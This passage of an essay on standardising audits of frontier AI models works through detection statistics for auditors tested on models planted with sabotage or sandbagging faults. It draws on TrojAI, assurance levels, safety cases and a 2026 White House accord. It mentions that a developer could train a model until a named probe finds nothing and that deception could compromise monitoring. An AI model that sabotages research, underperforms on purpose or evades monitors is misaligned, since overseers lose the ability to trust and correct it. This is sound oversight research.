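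The testers released some of the models for practice, and NIST, the US standards institute, kept the others on its own servers. Research teams submitted detection software, which NIST ran without an internet connection. A team could still raise its score by submitting many slightly different versions, so the testers held back an extra set of models to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the test. Almost the same design could be used to compare auditors of frontier models.

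Suppose an organiser makes 40 copies of a language model. It trains 20 of them to sabotage safety research, and gives the other 20 similar training without the sabotage. An auditor who doesn't know which is which flags 17 of the 20 planted models and 2 of the 20 clean ones. The detection rate *d* is therefore 85% and the false-alarm rate *f* is 10%. If the same auditor then flags a real model, the probability that it has the fault also depends on *p*, the share of real models that have it:

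P(fault | flagged) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If *p* is 5%, 100 of every 2,000 models have the fault, and the auditor flags 85 of them. It also flags 190 of the 1,900 sound models. Only 85 of the 275 flagged models, or about 31%, have the fault. Of the 1,725 models the auditor clears, 15, or about 1%, have the fault.

Nobody knows the true value of *p* for a fault like sabotage, and the result depends heavily on it.

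| Share of models with the fault | Probability of the fault if flagged | Probability of the fault if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 78% | 7% |

A probability of 31% is too low to justify accusing a company of releasing a dangerous model, but it is a good reason to examine the model more closely. If a second method with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability would rise to about 79%, provided the two methods' errors were independent. Methods that use the same activations may well have the same errors.

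Forty models are also too few for precise figures. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 64% to 95% for the detection rate and from 3% to 30% for the false-alarm rate. The probability that a flagged model has the fault would be only 10% at the worst end of both intervals and 64% at the best. The organiser should add clean models first, because when a fault is rare, false alarms outnumber correct detections. If the auditor flagged 20 of 200 clean models, the interval for the false-alarm rate would narrow to about 7% to 15%.

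A standard would also need an acceptance criterion for auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) contains one that drafters could adapt. In each game, one team prepared five models, some of which might deliberately underperform on certain tests, and another team had to identify those models. To win, the second team had to do all of the following:

- put the probability of deliberate underperformance at 90% or more for every model that did it
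- put it at 50% or less for every sound model
- give evidence for each accusation that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity

The evidence rule is worth copying because a regulator cannot act on a guess, even a correct one. The 50% limit is generous because an auditor could judge sound models at random and still meet it.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

The main weakness of reference samples is that planting a fault can leave traces that a natural fault would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained narrowly, for example on false facts about baking cakes. It compared each model's activations before and after this training, using only the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of random, unrelated web texts. The differences still revealed the subject of the training. For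 one of the baking models, they pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only prompt the models.

An auditor could therefore pass the comparison by noticing that a model had recently received narrow training, without being able to recognise sabotage. Other experiments also suggest that how researchers plant a fault affects how easily auditors can detect it. Reese and colleagues found trojans much easier to detect when all the models came from the same original model. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues report average success rates from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how they planted and concealed the same 14 behaviours.

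If the auditor in the example found 85% of planted faults but only 40% of natural ones, the probability of a fault in a flagged model would fall from 31% to 17%. In a cleared model, it would rise from about 1% to 3%. An audit report based on the planted-fault figures would therefore overstate the audit's reliability.

Organisers can reduce the problem by mixing unrelated data into the training. This mostly removed the traces in the narrow-training experiments, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. Organisers can also plant each fault in several ways. Natural faults that developers discovered later and preserved in old checkpoints would be the best test, but they are scarce and developers would have to share them. Even ten would give some idea of whether success with planted faults carries over to natural ones.

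The clean models can also cause problems, because they may contain faults that nobody planted. In TrojAI, models often developed trojan-like weaknesses on their own, for instance by associating cows with grassy backgrounds. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, partly because detectors reacted to ordinary classification errors. An organiser should therefore investigate each apparent false alarm before counting it against the auditor, who may have found a real fault.

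Results may not transfer between types of model either. Detection techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and the largest language models in TrojAI had only 9 billion parameters. A good result on small models would therefore be weak evidence that an auditor can examine a frontier model. But an auditor who cannot find a planted fault in a small model is unlikely to find a subtler one in a large model, so the comparison is more useful for ruling auditors out.

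### What does not carry over

The European timetable is far too slow for frontier models. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about 41 months after the Commission's first request, while leading developers release new models several times a year. IARPA's TrojAI programme shows how quickly evaluation methods can become outdated. IARPA announced it in February 2019, the same month OpenAI announced GPT-2, and the programme's first tests used image classifiers. By 2024 it was testing language models, for which Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

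Pass marks are hard to transfer to frontier models because they depend on use. Missing 15% of faults might be tolerable in a model that drafts emails, but not in one that runs a company's safety research with little supervision. A sectoral standard could set the mark for high-risk systems, but a frontier model has no single sector, and its developer cannot foresee every use. Drafters might do better to tie the mark to what the model can do and which systems it can access.

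Consensus is also a poor way to choose among immature methods. Researchers still disagree about which interpretability tools work, so a committee that needs broad agreement might only require auditors to document the method they chose, or might not require them to examine the model's internals at all.

Self-assessment is the part of the European standards system least worth using for frontier models. Providers of CV-screening tools are allowed to assess themselves partly because there are too few outside assessors. That shortage matters much less for frontier models, because only a handful of companies build them and each can afford an audit. These companies also have strong commercial reasons to release a model on time, which could bias a self-assessment.

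### Assurance levels, safety cases and the White House accord

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Access to models | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Through an API, including written reasoning and several versions | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
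| 2 | Partial access to internals, with the safeguards removed if necessary | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full white-box access to all models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Weights, training data and checks of the hardware | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

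They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 if major investment began soon. Nobody could yet deliver the level that includes full access to internals when they wrote.

The assurance levels would tell readers how much an auditor could see, which they now have to work out from several pages of terms. But the levels grade access and effort, not skill. Level 3 calls for "comprehensive interpretability research" without specifying what that research must be able to find. An auditor could have access to every weight and activation and still miss a fault, so a report should state the auditor's detection and false-alarm rates on reference samples next to the assurance level.

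Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. It could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit from such a system, though these rules would also make their work harder.

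A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is safe. For example, a developer might claim that its model will not sabotage safety research, and support this with the claims that the model has no tendency to do so and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Each claim needs evidence, and an auditor can challenge the weakest one. If the evidence for the first supporting claim is that an auditor found no such tendency, the auditor's results in tests with planted faults indicate how strong that evidence is.

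Safety cases suit frontier models because the argument can change with the model, and no committee has to agree on one method for everyone. But the developer writes the argument and may leave out the claim that would fail. Bisconti and Galisai think assessors need a common template and vocabulary to challenge the logic of such arguments, and expect both to take time to develop. At level 2, auditors would check most or all of the safety case rather than accept the developer's summary.

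The White House accord is the least detailed of the three proposals but has the nearest deadlines. President Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment.
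2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor may therefore start a month before the company has settled the standards to check. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

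*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is slightly unfair, because the accord provides for outside auditors, which the AI Act does not require for most high-risk systems. But the companies choose the auditors, write their own minimum standards and will meet to agree on best practices. A company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who checks only that its monitoring team exists and files reports.

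People who audit technology companies have noticed the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless competitors who undercut them. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is still right. The European system has a partial answer. The six companies could agree to hire only auditors who have been compared with others on the same reference samples and have published their error rates.

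### Would a standard now fix poor methods in place?

TrojAI's results are a good reason to wait before writing specific detection methods into a standard. One family of its methods looked for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. They were fast and worked best on small models, but became much less effective on large, complex ones. If a committee had written them into a standard during the early rounds, laboratories would have bought the software, trained their staff and sought accreditation for it. Developers could have kept passing the test after it had stopped finding trojans, and a better method would have had to replace one that already had official approval. If a standard named a particular probe, a developer could also train its model until that probe found nothing, even though the fault remained.

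Standards bodies can publish provisional documents. ISO reviews a technical specification within three years, and must convert or withdraw a publicly available specification within six. Neither type of document would give a presumption of conformity, so an authority could reject a weak method, even one recommended in the document. Waiting also carries a risk, because developers and assessors are already negotiating their own terms, and a poor method can become normal practice through contracts that no outsider reviews.

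TrojAI's first main score heavily penalised confident mistakes, so teams spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities they reported. The organisers later switched to a score that measured how well a detector separated models with trojans from clean ones.

The case for waiting to standardise is stronger for auditing methods than for tests of auditors. A provisional standard for these tests could require withheld samples, enough clean models to measure false alarms, and new faults in every round, while leaving the choice of method to the auditor. If sparse autoencoders found fewer faults than simple prompting in the tests, auditors could switch tools without waiting for a committee to revise the standard. Auditors would get better at finding the kinds of faults that were planted than at finding others, so the organiser should choose new ones for each round instead of using a list fixed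 in a standard that may stay in force for six years.
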